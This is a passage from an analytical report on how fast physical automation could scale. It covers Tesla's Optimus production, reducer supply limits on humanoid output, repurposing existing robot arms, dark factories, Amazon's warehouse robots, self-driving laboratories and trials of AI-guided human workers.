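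Reaching full speed will take much longer. Musk said in October that most of the line was in place but that reaching a rate of a million robots a year would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla is also building a factory in Texas for a second line, where it eventually wants to make 10 million robots a year. Zhou reports that construction began at the end of March 2026 and that most of the main steel frame was up by September. Tesla will still have to install and test the machinery inside.

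Tesla hasn't disclosed how many robots it makes. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives no capacity for either production line. The next update called Fremont an "Early Ramp" without a target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Lambert cites a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Even 300 a week would be about 16,000 a year, as many humanoids as the whole world made in 2025. But Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing, training and data collection, and they aren't the version it plans to sell.

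Tesla managers reportedly want to make more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026 and eventually about 20,000 a week, or roughly a million a year. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 in one year would mean doubling output every 2.8 months. A single new production line can grow faster than a whole industry, but Tesla's record is a reason for doubt. The company reached its goal of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week about half a year late, according to Fortune (2026).

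Its record with Optimus is worse. The table compares Musk's earlier predictions, from Morris (2024) and Electrek, with what happened.

| Date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Robots working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, with deliveries to other companies in 2025 | In January 2026, Musk said none were doing useful work |
| July 2024 | Low production in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 | Early production for Tesla's own use in October 2026 |
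| January 2025 | Roughly 10,000 robots built that year | Only a few hundred after nearly eight months |

Musk now puts large-scale production of Tesla's humanoid robots in late 2027, according to Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025).

Trouble with the hands causes some of the delay, but Musk also blames the number of new parts. Optimus has more than 10,000 unique parts, and he says production can go only as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part". A company designing an electric car can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. For Optimus, Musk said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has to create one or make the parts itself. Lambert adds that suppliers have struggled to maintain quality as volumes rise and that some parts don't line up on the assembly line.

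If Optimus used six planetary reducers, like the robot in Epoch's calculation, the Fremont line would need six million a year at full capacity, twice the world's current output. Tesla makes many of its own parts, so it may not need to buy reducers from existing suppliers, but somebody would still have to build the factories and machines to make them.

### How many humanoids by the end of 2030?

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts by supposing that the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. Companies would then spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030.

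| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 million to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule |
| More than 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

The estimates are lower than the 10 million to 30 million that wartime growth suggests, because building planes and tanks didn't require such a large increase in the supply of precision reducers. Production of other robots could grow faster. Four-legged robots have fewer small, precise reducers, and their makers could plausibly produce 8 million to 15 million a year. Drone makers could produce 100 million to 200 million without hitting hard limits.

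Market forecasts for humanoids are much lower than Epoch's estimate. IDC expects just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, and TechNode gives a projection of 500,000. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone. These forecasts predict how many robots customers will buy, while Epoch estimates how many factories could make if customers suddenly wanted as many as possible, so the two don't conflict. If control software improves only gradually, the market forecasts may be the better guide, and today's output of reducers would be almost enough for the number of robots they predict.

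The demand shock in 2027 is an assumption, not a prediction. A later shock would make the dates later, but factories might already be making more robots and parts by then, so growth from there could take less time.

Even if the world built 10 million robots a year, they would do only a small share of its physical work. If each lasted three years, the number in use would level off at 30 million. Working nonstop, they would supply as many hours as 126 million people on a 40-hour week, compared with the billions of people who do physical jobs.

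### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

A much higher estimate comes from Benjamin Todd, who writes about the economics of AI. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggested in 2025 that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years. He started with the weight of the cars that the world makes:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

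An 80 kg robot weighs far less than a car, so the same weight of material would make about 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumed that factories would be only half as good at making robots as at making cars, which reduces the estimate to about 840 million, or roughly a billion.

Todd offered this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is useful for showing that the world has enough heavy industry and raw materials. He warned that another input, such as a particular sensor, might run short. Epoch's work suggests that shortages of this kind are the main problem. Building a billion robots a year with six planetary reducers each would take six billion reducers a year, 2,000 times today's output. The most optimistic expansion that Denain and Rivière consider for 2030 is 30-fold.

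Estimating by floor space also gives a much lower figure than estimating by weight. At 0.1 cars per square foot a year, the world's car industry would occupy about 900 million square feet. At the 0.09 humanoids per square foot that Epoch expects of RoboFab, the same space could make about 81 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure of a billion. Better factories might fit in more production, because robots are smaller than cars, but they would need to make about twelve times as many robots per square foot to reach a billion.

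The two estimates also cover different periods, up to five years for Todd and three years after the demand shock for Epoch. The extra time isn't enough to explain the difference between the estimates, because factories would have to double their output every 3.6 months to go from 10 million robots a year at the end of 2030 to a billion two years later.

One reader objected that Todd was wrong to treat factories as the bottleneck, arguing that problems with the flow of parts from several layers of suppliers usually stop production. The reader also argued that precise robots resemble medical robots more than cars, and that each would need careful calibration. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for simple humanoids, since companies shipped 16,000 in one quarter of 2026, but the point about suppliers matches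 Tesla's experience.

Todd also considered what would happen if companies couldn't use car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year takes almost 17 doublings, which would take about 17 years at one doubling a year, or just over eight if humanoid production somehow kept doubling every six months. The 17-year figure is close to a more sceptical estimate in the discussion between Cotra and Lee, that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

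## How much could machines already in use shorten the wait?

New robots would take years to build in large numbers, but factories already contain about 5 million robot arms. Most repeat a few fixed motions, although their joints and motors could do much more. Better AI could put some of that ability to use within months, mainly in factories, warehouses, mines and laboratories. It would help much less in homes, hospitals and repair work, where there are few machines to upgrade.

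In early 2025, the Financial Times article *AI does not mean the robots are coming* argued that AI would transform existing machines long before it made androids practical, because the hardest problems with androids are physical. A car already has everything it needs to move, and driving depends almost entirely on vision.

### Five million arms

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, 59% of them in China. Electronics makers were the biggest buyers there, followed by car makers (Popa, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, 2026).

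The federation expects annual installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If they grow steadily in between, factories will install about 2.9 million robots over those four years. Market forecasts for humanoids reach only about half a million a year by 2030.

The federation counts only some of the machines that an AI could operate. Its definition covers multipurpose manipulators that users can reprogram and that move along at least three axes (quoted in Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020). This leaves out conveyors, cranes, excavators, lorries and machine tools, which cut metal under computer control but can't do much else.

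### Why most arms repeat one job

To program an arm, an engineer usually steers it to each point along a path with a hand-held controller called a teach pendant and records the position. The arm then replays the path with little or no information about what is in front of it. If a bracket arrives five millimetres out of place, the weld misses by the same distance. Factories therefore need clamps, feeders and fixtures that put every part in exactly the same position.

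Programming a robot arm is slow. The International Federation of Robotics' *Traditional robot programming vs AI & machine vision*, a guest article by the marketing chief of the welding-software company Abagy, gives the example of a part with three seams to weld, which takes 1 hour 35 minutes to program with a teach pendant. The arm can't do other work during that time. Engineers can write the program in a simulation instead, but they must still correct it on the real arm, because the real parts and clamps never quite match the virtual ones. Each robot manufacturer also uses its own programming language.

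Programming time hardly matters in a long production run, because 95 minutes spread over 10,000 parts adds only about half a second to each. In a run of ten parts, it adds nine and a half minutes to each, and a human welder might well finish a part in that time.

The same article puts programming and integration at 50% to 70% of the cost of a robot application. If their share of the total is f, then

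cost of integration / cost of everything else = f / (1 − f)

If integration makes up 50% of a robot system's total cost, it costs as much as everything else combined, including the arm, gripper, table and fence. At 70%, it costs about 2.3 times as much. If the arm accounts for half of everything else, integration costs between two and nearly five times as much as the arm. A large integration firm told MIT researchers that "robots are now inexpensive, but integration is not", according to The Robot Report. Even a small change to a production line often means paying an integrator to come back.

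### What better AI could change

Better perception would let an arm work with parts that arrive in any position. Amazon's Robin arms, for example, pick parcels out of a jumbled pile. Amazon trained a model on records of earlier attempts to predict which parcel an arm could grip. This raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, as Zhong (2026) reports in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*. The increase cut failures by almost a fifth.

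AI could also do most of the programming. Abagy's welding system finds the seams in a 3D model of the part and works out a path for the torch. It then scans the real part and corrects the path. Abagy, which sells the system, says this takes ten minutes for three seams that took 95 minutes to program with a teach pendant. Welding suits this approach because the 3D model already contains most of the necessary information. A more general AI might read the instructions written for human workers, write the code in the controller's language, and test it in a simulation.

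Recovery from errors may be the most valuable improvement. An arm that handles one part a minute and succeeds 99.9% of the time will fail about 1.4 times a day. If every failure stops the arm until someone arrives, nobody can leave it running over a weekend. If the AI can clear up nine out of ten failures by itself, the arm will need a person only about once a week.

Robot arms would be worth using for small orders if they could be switched between jobs faster. In *Models Matter* (2026), robots learned four industrial assembly tasks, which the researchers had validated with German companies.

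| Task | Time to learn | Robot's time per cycle | Person's time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 3 hours | 4 min 20 s | 1 min 5 s |
| B | about 1.5 hours | 1 min 15 s | 20 s |
| C | about 1 hour | 5 min 50 s | 1 min 20 s |
| D | about 20 minutes | 15 s | 5 s |

The robots were three to four and a half times slower than people, but each could do about as much in a week as one full-time employee by working around the clock. This only works if the robot rarely needs help and someone has supplied enough parts to last the night.

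### One soldering station before and after

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka gives an unusually detailed account of adding AI to a working production line for electric motors. Machines already did most of the work, but a person still had to insert three flexible cables into each motor and solder them. The holes are only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres wider than the cables, and both vary in position.

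The company installed two arms in an existing automation cell and added cameras, a force sensor and a laser scanner. The station now works like this:

1. A worker loads motors and cables every 12 to 15 minutes.
2. A learned controller looks through a camera on the robot's wrist and adjusts the gripper until the motor's three holes appear in a standard position. The robot then picks up the motor and places it in a holder.
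3. A second learned controller guides each cable into its hole. If the force sensor detects that the cable is stuck, the robot pulls back a few millimetres and tries again.
4. The other arm solders the cable, again under learned control, and cleans the soldering tip.
5. A worker removes the finished motor and tests it.

Conventional programming controls the order of the steps and all the predictable movements. The engineers used learning only where the parts varied, and each task needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data.

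The robots made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes. Two of the 324 soldered connections failed because the software wrongly registered the cable as fully inserted. A worker found both during testing and fixed each in about 47 seconds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who solders | A person | Two robot arms |
| Time to solder one motor | 141 s | 159 s |
| Order of coating, soldering and testing | One after another | At the same time |
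| Time per motor for all three | 319 s | 160 to 176 s |
| Motors per hour | about 11 | 20 to 22 |

The robots were slower than an experienced worker, but output at this stage could almost double. Before the change, one person ran the machine that coats the circuit boards, then soldered, then tested. Now that person can coat and test while the robots solder. The worker is as busy as before, because coating and testing still take 156 seconds per motor.

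The gain for the whole factory is much smaller. A motor takes 3,197 seconds in total to make, and Kim and colleagues estimate that the new station raises overall output by about 5%. That estimate assumes output depends on the total time each motor takes. On a line where every stage runs at once, the slowest stage limits output. Output could nearly double if soldering was by far the slowest stage, or stay the same if another stage was slower.

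The project used only twenty minutes of data, but development and installation took over a year. The engineers had to divide the job into steps, choose what data each controller would use and find out how things went wrong. They also tested a general robot model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which might have saved that effort, but with the same small amount of data it was worse at inserting cables than a conventional vision-guided program. An AI that could do the engineers' work would probably shorten the process considerably, because much of the year went into design and debugging.

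### What software alone can't fix

Many robot arms have controllers that accept only a finished program. An AI that watches a cable bend has to correct the arm's movement many times a second, which such a controller may not allow. Manufacturers are starting to open their systems. Demaitre (2026) reports in *FANUC America to invest $90M in U.S. robot manufacturing* that FANUC, which has made over a million industrial robots, has released software that connects its arms to a widely used open-source robotics system and lets an outside computer stream movements to them. Older equipment is harder to connect, and large manufacturers struggle to combine new robots with technology that is 15 to 20 years old, according to The Robot Report. But the number of industrial robots has more than doubled in seven years, so over half of them must be less than seven years old.

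An arm without cameras or force sensors can't benefit from better perception. Cameras are cheap, but someone has to light the scene, mount the cameras where the arm won't block their view, and calibrate them. The Neuromeka station needed its force sensor because the cameras couldn't show whether a cable was stuck.

Large arms usually work inside a safety cage because they move fast and can kill someone. The cage makes it hard for people to step in and help, and parts have to enter through a hatch or on a conveyor. A more careful AI doesn't make it legal to remove the cage. Neuromeka's robots worked without a fence, slowing down when a laser scanner detected someone nearby and stopping if the person came closer, but the company describes the safety system as an uncertified research prototype.

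An unsuitable gripper is often the hardest limitation for better AI to overcome. Factories choose each gripper for one job, and suction cups chosen for sheet metal can't hold a cable. Some arms have no gripper, only a welding torch or a paint sprayer. Engineers can fit a different tool, but it may need its own power supply, air hose and control software.

Some machines, such as arms that weld car bodies around the clock, already do about as much as they can, though AI might save a few seconds per weld. The biggest gains would come from arms that stand idle at night or between orders. The federation's headline figures count robots, not the hours they work, so they don't show how much of the time robots are idle.

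### Who works in a dark factory?

A dark factory, also called a lights-out factory, can run with almost nobody on the production floor, though most of these factories still employ people.

| Factory | What the machines do | Who still works there |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, Beijing (phones) | 81% of production | 220 people per line |
| Gree, Zhuhai (air conditioners) | 80% of the process | 20 people on a 480-metre line, down from over 70 |
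| FANUC, Japan (robots and machine tools) | Cut parts through nights and weekends | People who assemble spindles and heavy parts alongside robots |
| Ansteel, Guanbaoshan (iron ore) | Process ore from start to finish | Staff in a control centre 2 km away |

Gree's figures come from Yan (2026), in *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China*, and FANUC's from the company's own *Introduction of Factories*.

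Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi* gives the clearest comparison, although it relies on the company's figures. A conventional line employed about 450 people and made 300 phones an hour, while the new one employs 220 and makes 600. If those headcounts are per shift, the labor per phone has fallen from 90 minutes to 22. People still clean camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians respond when the system raises an alarm. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* adds that people also handle supervision and maintenance. It also corrects Xiaomi's claim of one phone a second, since the factory's annual output works out to one every 3.15 seconds.

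AI could take over a lot of the supervision, because the machines already send their data to a central computer. People would still have to do the delicate handling and maintenance, such as replacing worn bearings, though AI could reduce maintenance by preventing more breakdowns.

Dark factories also show how much a company can gain by connecting machines it already understands. At a machine-tool maker in Shenyang, one person used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand. Robot arms and automatic carts now load them day and night, so the machines cut metal the same way as before but spend less time idle. A manager told Xinhua, in *探访“黑灯工厂”* (2026), that production efficiency had risen by 50%.

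Most factories can't do this. The Star's *China's smaller manufacturers look to catch the automation wave* (2025) describes a printing company near Shanghai where workers feed instruction manuals into folding machines by hand. Full automation is a long way off for small companies like this one. Better AI would make robots cheaper to program, but a workshop without any would still have to buy them.

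### Amazon's million robots

Amazon has more than a million robots, but only a few thousand can pick up individual items. The rest mostly move goods. The most common kind slides under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the product. Amazon acquired this technology in 2012, and it succeeded early because the robot doesn't have to recognise or grip what is on the shelves.

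Taking products off the shelves is still difficult. Zhong reports that Vulcan, an arm that works on the highest and lowest shelves, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) in early 2025. It also passed about 19% of requests to people without trying, because it couldn't find a way to do them. If both figures cover the same set of requests, Vulcan completed about 73%. Every failure adds time, because a mobile robot then has to carry the shelves to a person.

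Robots are doing a little better at putting products onto the shelves. Amazon's workers do this more than 14 billion times a year, pushing each item into a crowded fabric compartment behind elastic bands. In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,000 robot attempts in a working warehouse.

| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% |
| Item didn't fit, and the robot kept hold of it | 9.3% |
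| Something fell on the floor | 3.8% |
| Other problems, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |
| Something was damaged | 0.2% |

The robots stored 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. A person still checked the incoming products and fed them to three robot stations. Letting the software learn which items would fit where made the robots about 7% faster.

These results depended on new hardware. Amazon's engineers built a gripper with a small conveyor belt on each of its two paddles and a thin metal plank that pushes other items aside. A separate robot holds the elastic bands open. Hudson and colleagues credit the robot's shape with making the problem manageable. The same software on an ordinary arm would probably produce much worse results.

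Manufacturing wouldn't be much of an obstacle in this case. Amazon designed the stations to handle 80% of its products and to run at least 20 hours a day. If each station handled 224 items an hour, Amazon would need about 7,000 of them to do 80% of the work, which is a small number for a company with a million robots. The error rate is a bigger problem, because 4.8% of attempts caused a defect, which would mean hundreds of millions of defects a year at that scale.

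Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026, but it doesn't keep every design. It introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*.

Amazon still employs more than 1.5 million people, and partial automation has had mixed effects on worker safety. Ifeng's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) cites a study that found 40% fewer serious injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries linked to repetitive movement. The robots had taken over the walking and carrying, which left people to reach and grasp all day.

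### Machines that people steer

Robotaxis are the best-known machines in which AI has replaced a human operator, but mining companies adopted driverless vehicles earlier. Komatsu put autonomous haul trucks into commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, and Caterpillar sells them too. Mines suit these trucks because one company owns the roads, knows where every vehicle is and can keep people away.

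Excavators are harder to automate, since soil varies and each scoop changes the shape of the ground. Even so, Built Robotics sells equipment that lets ordinary excavators dig trenches without an operator. Excavators with electronic controls are fairly simple to convert. If the levers open the hydraulic valves directly, engineers first have to add motors or new valves.

Today's systems do one kind of job on carefully prepared sites. A more general AI could read the site plan, switch to a different task and notice when a trench wall was about to collapse. It would still need people or other machines for work other than digging, such as joining the pipes in the trench.

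Surgical robots already make precise movements inside patients by copying the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. Hospitals have more than 10,000 of the most common type, the da Vinci. In 2025 a team led by Axel Krieger at Johns Hopkins University trained an AI to control a research version of it. The robot clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders from dead pigs, succeeding every time. This suggests that the arms are good enough for at least part of an operation, though the experiment was a long way from unsupervised surgery on a living patient, who bleeds, breathes and may have unusual anatomy.

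An AI could also operate undersea vehicles by sending the same commands that pilots on ships send now. Pilots use these vehicles to turn valves and connect equipment on the seabed, and the industry often designs the connectors to suit the vehicles' simple grippers. The AI would have to cope with currents and cloudy water, but pilots do too, using the same camera images.

There are too few of these machines to relieve a general shortage of robots, but they matter because they can do valuable work that people can't easily do by hand. An AI that could operate them might let a hospital or an offshore company use them for more hours a day without waiting years to train more operators.

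### Laboratories that run their own experiments

A self-driving laboratory is one in which an AI chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Many of the machines are ordinary laboratory equipment, such as devices that dispense measured amounts of liquid and instruments that analyse the result. A typical run works like this:

1. A scientist sets a goal, such as a cheaper mixture, and lists the ingredients and limits.
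2. The AI proposes a batch of experiments. Some are close to the best result so far, and others test combinations it knows little about.
3. Software checks that the equipment can carry out the plan and translates it into commands for each machine.
4. The machines measure, mix and heat the ingredients. Robot arms or tracks carry the samples to the instruments.
5. The measurements go back to the AI, together with a record of what the machines actually did. The AI revises its ideas and proposes the next batch.

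The third step is a bottleneck in many laboratories because each instrument has its own software. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) and *PUDA* (2026) both propose a common layer between the AI and the equipment. The problem resembles that of closed controllers in factories, and an AI good at programming could help solve it.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture of cell extracts and chemicals, without living cells. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 different reactions and the laboratory carried them out. The best mixture cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the previous best.

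At one reaction a minute, a person would need 15 working weeks of uninterrupted pipetting to prepare 36,000 reactions. But people still had to prepare and load the chemicals and improve some of the procedures. The task was also well suited to automation, because every experiment used small amounts of liquid and gave a clear numerical result. The companies optimised the mixture for one protein, so it may not work as well for others.

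Solids are harder to handle, since powders clump and stick. Berkeley's A-Lab nevertheless makes inorganic compounds from powders. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes one AI there that searches the literature for ideas, another that plans the recipe, and a third that controls the robot arms and analyses the product. In an earlier 17-day run, the laboratory made 36 target compounds, or about two a day, with little human help. Making more samples is of limited use if the software misidentifies them, and outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave of University College London, later disputed the automated analysis that had identified the products of that run.

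Both of those laboratories were built for automation. Mobile robots may make it possible to upgrade an ordinary one, because they can carry samples between instruments that stay in place. *Materials Informatics* (2026) describes an early robot chemist that could move around a standard laboratory. More recently, Dai, Cooper and colleagues used mobile robots to link a synthesis machine to two analytical instruments that human chemists could still use (cited in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

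Robots could get much more out of instruments that stand idle outside working hours. An instrument that people use for 40 hours a week is free for the other 128. If a robot loaded it at night and at weekends, the instrument could run about four times as many samples. A microscope with a six-month waiting list is probably busy already, so it offers no such gain. Robot loading also wouldn't help much with equipment that needs frequent adjustment by hand.

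### Early uses and jobs that need new bodies

The table gives a rough judgement of what existing machines could do within a year or two of much better AI.

| Need | Machines already available | What is missing | Could it start early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding and cutting in small batches | Robot arms, machine tools | Cameras, open controllers | Yes |
| Running automated factories at night | Most of the factory | Recovery from errors, stocks of parts | Yes |
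| Hauling and digging on closed sites | Trucks, excavators | Sensors, electronic controls | Yes |
| Testing liquid mixtures | Dispensers, instruments | Links between machines | Yes |
| Picking varied products | Some arms | Better grippers | Partly |
| Surgery | Surgical robots | Evidence of safety | Only parts of operations |
| Repairing machinery | Very few | Mobile robots with capable hands | No |
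| Housework and personal care | Almost none | Mobile robots that are safe near people | No |

For the jobs near the top, an owner controls the site, and the machines are already strong and precise enough. The jobs at the bottom take place around people or in cramped spaces. An arm bolted to a factory floor can't change someone's bed, however intelligent the software controlling it.

Suppose, optimistically, that better AI let half of the existing robot arms do an extra 40 hours a week of work that people do now, at the same speed as a person. That would add the labour of 2.5 million full-time workers, or about 600,000 humanoids running without a break. At the current rate of humanoid production, the arms could provide this labour years before humanoids did, though it would still be a tiny fraction of the world's physical work.

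The extra work could have an outsized effect if some of it went into making robots. The supply of precision gearboxes is likely to limit humanoid production, and machine tools cut the gears. If robot arms and carts kept those tools running through the night, as they do in Shenyang, gearbox makers could increase output before building new factories. They would gain little if their tools already run day and night, and people would still have to inspect the gears and replace worn cutters.

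## Could people do the physical work under AI direction?

People could do much of the physical work under AI direction, and could start sooner than robots because they already have capable hands. In some trials, beginners with computer guidance have done skilled jobs about as well as experienced workers. But the measured gains are far smaller than the tenfold rise in physical output that Davidson and Hadshar think possible. Today's AI is also poor at detecting workers' mistakes.

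In AI-directed human labour, a worker wears a camera and an earpiece, or a headset. The AI watches, tells the worker what to do next and warns them when something goes wrong. Forethought treats this as the first stage of an industrial explosion because it requires better AI but no new robots. The AI could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate many workers on one project.

### Repairing a pump

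Suppose a pump in a dairy starts to leak, and the only person on site has never repaired one.

| Step | What the AI supplies | What the worker supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | The likeliest cause, from the video and the pump's manual | Reaching the pump, wiping it clean, feeling for vibration |
| Make it safe | Which valves to close and which switch to lock | Closing them and testing that the power is off |
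| Open the pump | Which bolts to remove, and a record of where each part was | Freeing a stuck bolt without snapping it |
| Fit a new seal | The part number and which way round it goes | Sliding it on without tearing it |
| Close and test | The order and tightness of the bolts | Starting each thread straight and looking for drips |

The AI supplies mostly knowledge, which can be sent anywhere over a phone connection, while the worker supplies touch, force and the ability to squeeze behind a pipe. These are the hardest things for robots, so the AI and the worker complement each other well. But the AI can't feel when a bolt is about to snap, and a beginner who feels it may not know what it means.

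Fau, Ghobrial and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Performance in Bolt Torque Tightening Using a Connected Torque Wrench*, tested something close to the last step by asking 34 laboratory staff to tighten screws in a set order, once with paper instructions and once with a headset that pointed to each screw. The headset cut the average time from 10 minutes 23 seconds to 5 minutes 39 seconds. With paper, 68% of participants made at least one error, such as tightening the wrong screw. Nobody did with the headset, although the researchers excluded runs in which the software crashed or the headset slipped.

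The headset followed a fixed script and used no AI. It set the wrench and recorded the results automatically, while people using paper did both by hand, so part of the saving came from automating those two steps. An AI could write such scripts for thousands of different machines, a job that would take engineers a long time.

### Trials with beginners

The most impressive results come from a Harvard cleanroom, where researchers make microscopic devices. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave beginners goggles connected to several AI models. One model described the view from the goggles' camera, another identified the step the person had reached, and a third gave advice and checked for errors. Beginners with only a manual often failed to finish etching a silicon wafer, but those with the goggles were as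 productive as a typical experienced user. They also produced a coating of the right thickness at the first attempt.

The system identified four kinds of serious etching mistake with an average accuracy of 96%. In one case it detected that someone had entered 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30. But it used recordings of experts doing the same procedures, so it might do worse at a repair that nobody had filmed.

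The AI also helped plan new work. Lin and colleagues wanted to make thin, flexible brain probes from a rubbery plastic that the usual solvents damage. The AI proposed making the top layer separately and floating it into place. When the researchers found that layer hard to transfer, the AI suggested carrying it on a piece of silicone, which worked. Throughout this cycle of planning and testing, people did the delicate handling that would otherwise have needed a very capable laboratory robot.

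The evidence from medical scanning is more mixed. Scanning is a good test of guidance because a small hand movement can spoil the image. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, 240 patients each had one heart scan by an expert and one by a beginner with live AI guidance. Five cardiologists, who didn't know which was which, found no significant difference in what the scans showed about the heart's main features.

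Results were worse in rural and remote communities, where *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* reports usable images for 72% of attempts at one view of the heart and 55% at another. Operators had a day of laboratory training plus online teaching. Their scans improved after the first ten, so practice still mattered even with guidance. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* reports that guidance slowed beginners down on one view of the abdomen, from a median of 53 seconds to 85, and their images were no better.

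Guidance also seems to help beginners more than skilled workers. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) found that a headset saved time compared with a paper manual, but mainly for staff who had used the surgical instruments fewer than four times. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM)* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether headset guidance saves time, though most agree that it reduces errors.

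Little of this has reached ordinary workplaces. Generative AI of all kinds saved US installation, maintenance and repair workers about 1.5% of their hours in April 2026, compared with 2.0% in October 2024, according to a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Individual companies may do much better. BCG's *Reinventing Service Operations with AI* describes a transport company whose maintenance became 25% faster, with 40% less rework, after technicians received headsets. BCG helped run that project, so it has an interest in the result.

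### Noticing mistakes

A beginner repairing a pump needs to know whether the last step went well as much as what to do next. In *RegulAR*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) watched six people wearing headsets cook or set up equipment with an AI they could question. The participants rarely wanted the next step and instead asked things like "Is this right?" and "Can I move on?"

AI models are much weaker at checking a person's work than at giving instructions. *GuideMe* (2026), a test built from 2,458 videos of cooking, fitness and other activities, found that existing models gave instructions well but consistently failed to spot and correct errors. In an example from *Omni-Life* (2026), a user asked an assistant to watch the assembly of a toy vehicle and point out mistakes. The assistant commented in the first second, then stayed silent when the user fitted the excavator arm backwards.

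On one benchmark, some AI assistants detect mistakes less well than a rule based only on elapsed time. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, built a rule that ignores the video, reports a mistake 25 seconds into every step and declares the step finished at 30 seconds. It scored 0.373 for detecting mistakes, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct warnings and penalises false ones. No published model had scored above 0.27. The rule would be useless in a kitchen because it reports a mistake in every step that lasts long enough, so the result is evidence of weakness in the benchmark as much as in the models.

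False alarms are a serious problem in themselves. A large model, Qwen3.8-Max, raised one during 53% of the cooking steps that people were doing correctly. The assistant checks every five seconds, so even a small error rate adds up. If each check had a 7% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a one-minute step with 12 checks would have a

1 − 0.93¹² ≈ 58%

chance of at least one needless interruption. Workers would soon learn to ignore it.

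Better training may fix much of this. Chen trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same video. Both moments came equally long after their steps began, but only one of the steps was finished. The model couldn't use elapsed time to tell them apart, so it had to use the picture. It confirmed 59% of correct steps in time on the benchmark, compared with 30% for a published model of the same size.

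*TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that warns people before they make a mistake. Players assembled a tangram, a puzzle in which seven flat pieces form a picture, while the system followed their hands, predicted where each piece was going and sounded a warning if it didn't belong there. They made significantly fewer mistakes than they did with no guidance or with warnings given afterwards. A pump has many more parts than a tangram and more ways to go wrong, but early warnings would matter more there because some mistakes, such as tearing a seal, can't be undone.

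### Could output rise tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three possible gains.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, and a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People whose office work AI has taken over switch to physical jobs |

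The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to 10. They describe themselves as uncertain about every factor.

Pay is a poor measure of what advice could change, because a labourer may earn $26 an hour for dangerous work or for working in an expensive city. The comparison within firms is better, but it uses workers three standard deviations above the average, who produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. If performance follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good. Doubling average output would mean making everyone better than that, including people who are weaker, slower or less practised with their hands. The bolt trial shows that guidance can nearly double speed where reading and record-keeping take up much of the time, but it could do far less for someone carrying bricks.

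The threefold gain from better management is the least secure. Studies of firms put the gain from moving up two standard deviations at 1.7 to 3.7 times. But a top firm may have newer machines, a better location or a product that sells for more, and an AI manager couldn't copy those quickly. Davidson and Hadshar roughly correct for the machines by using two standard deviations instead of three. Top firms also tend to employ better workers, so multiplying the first two factors probably counts some gains twice.

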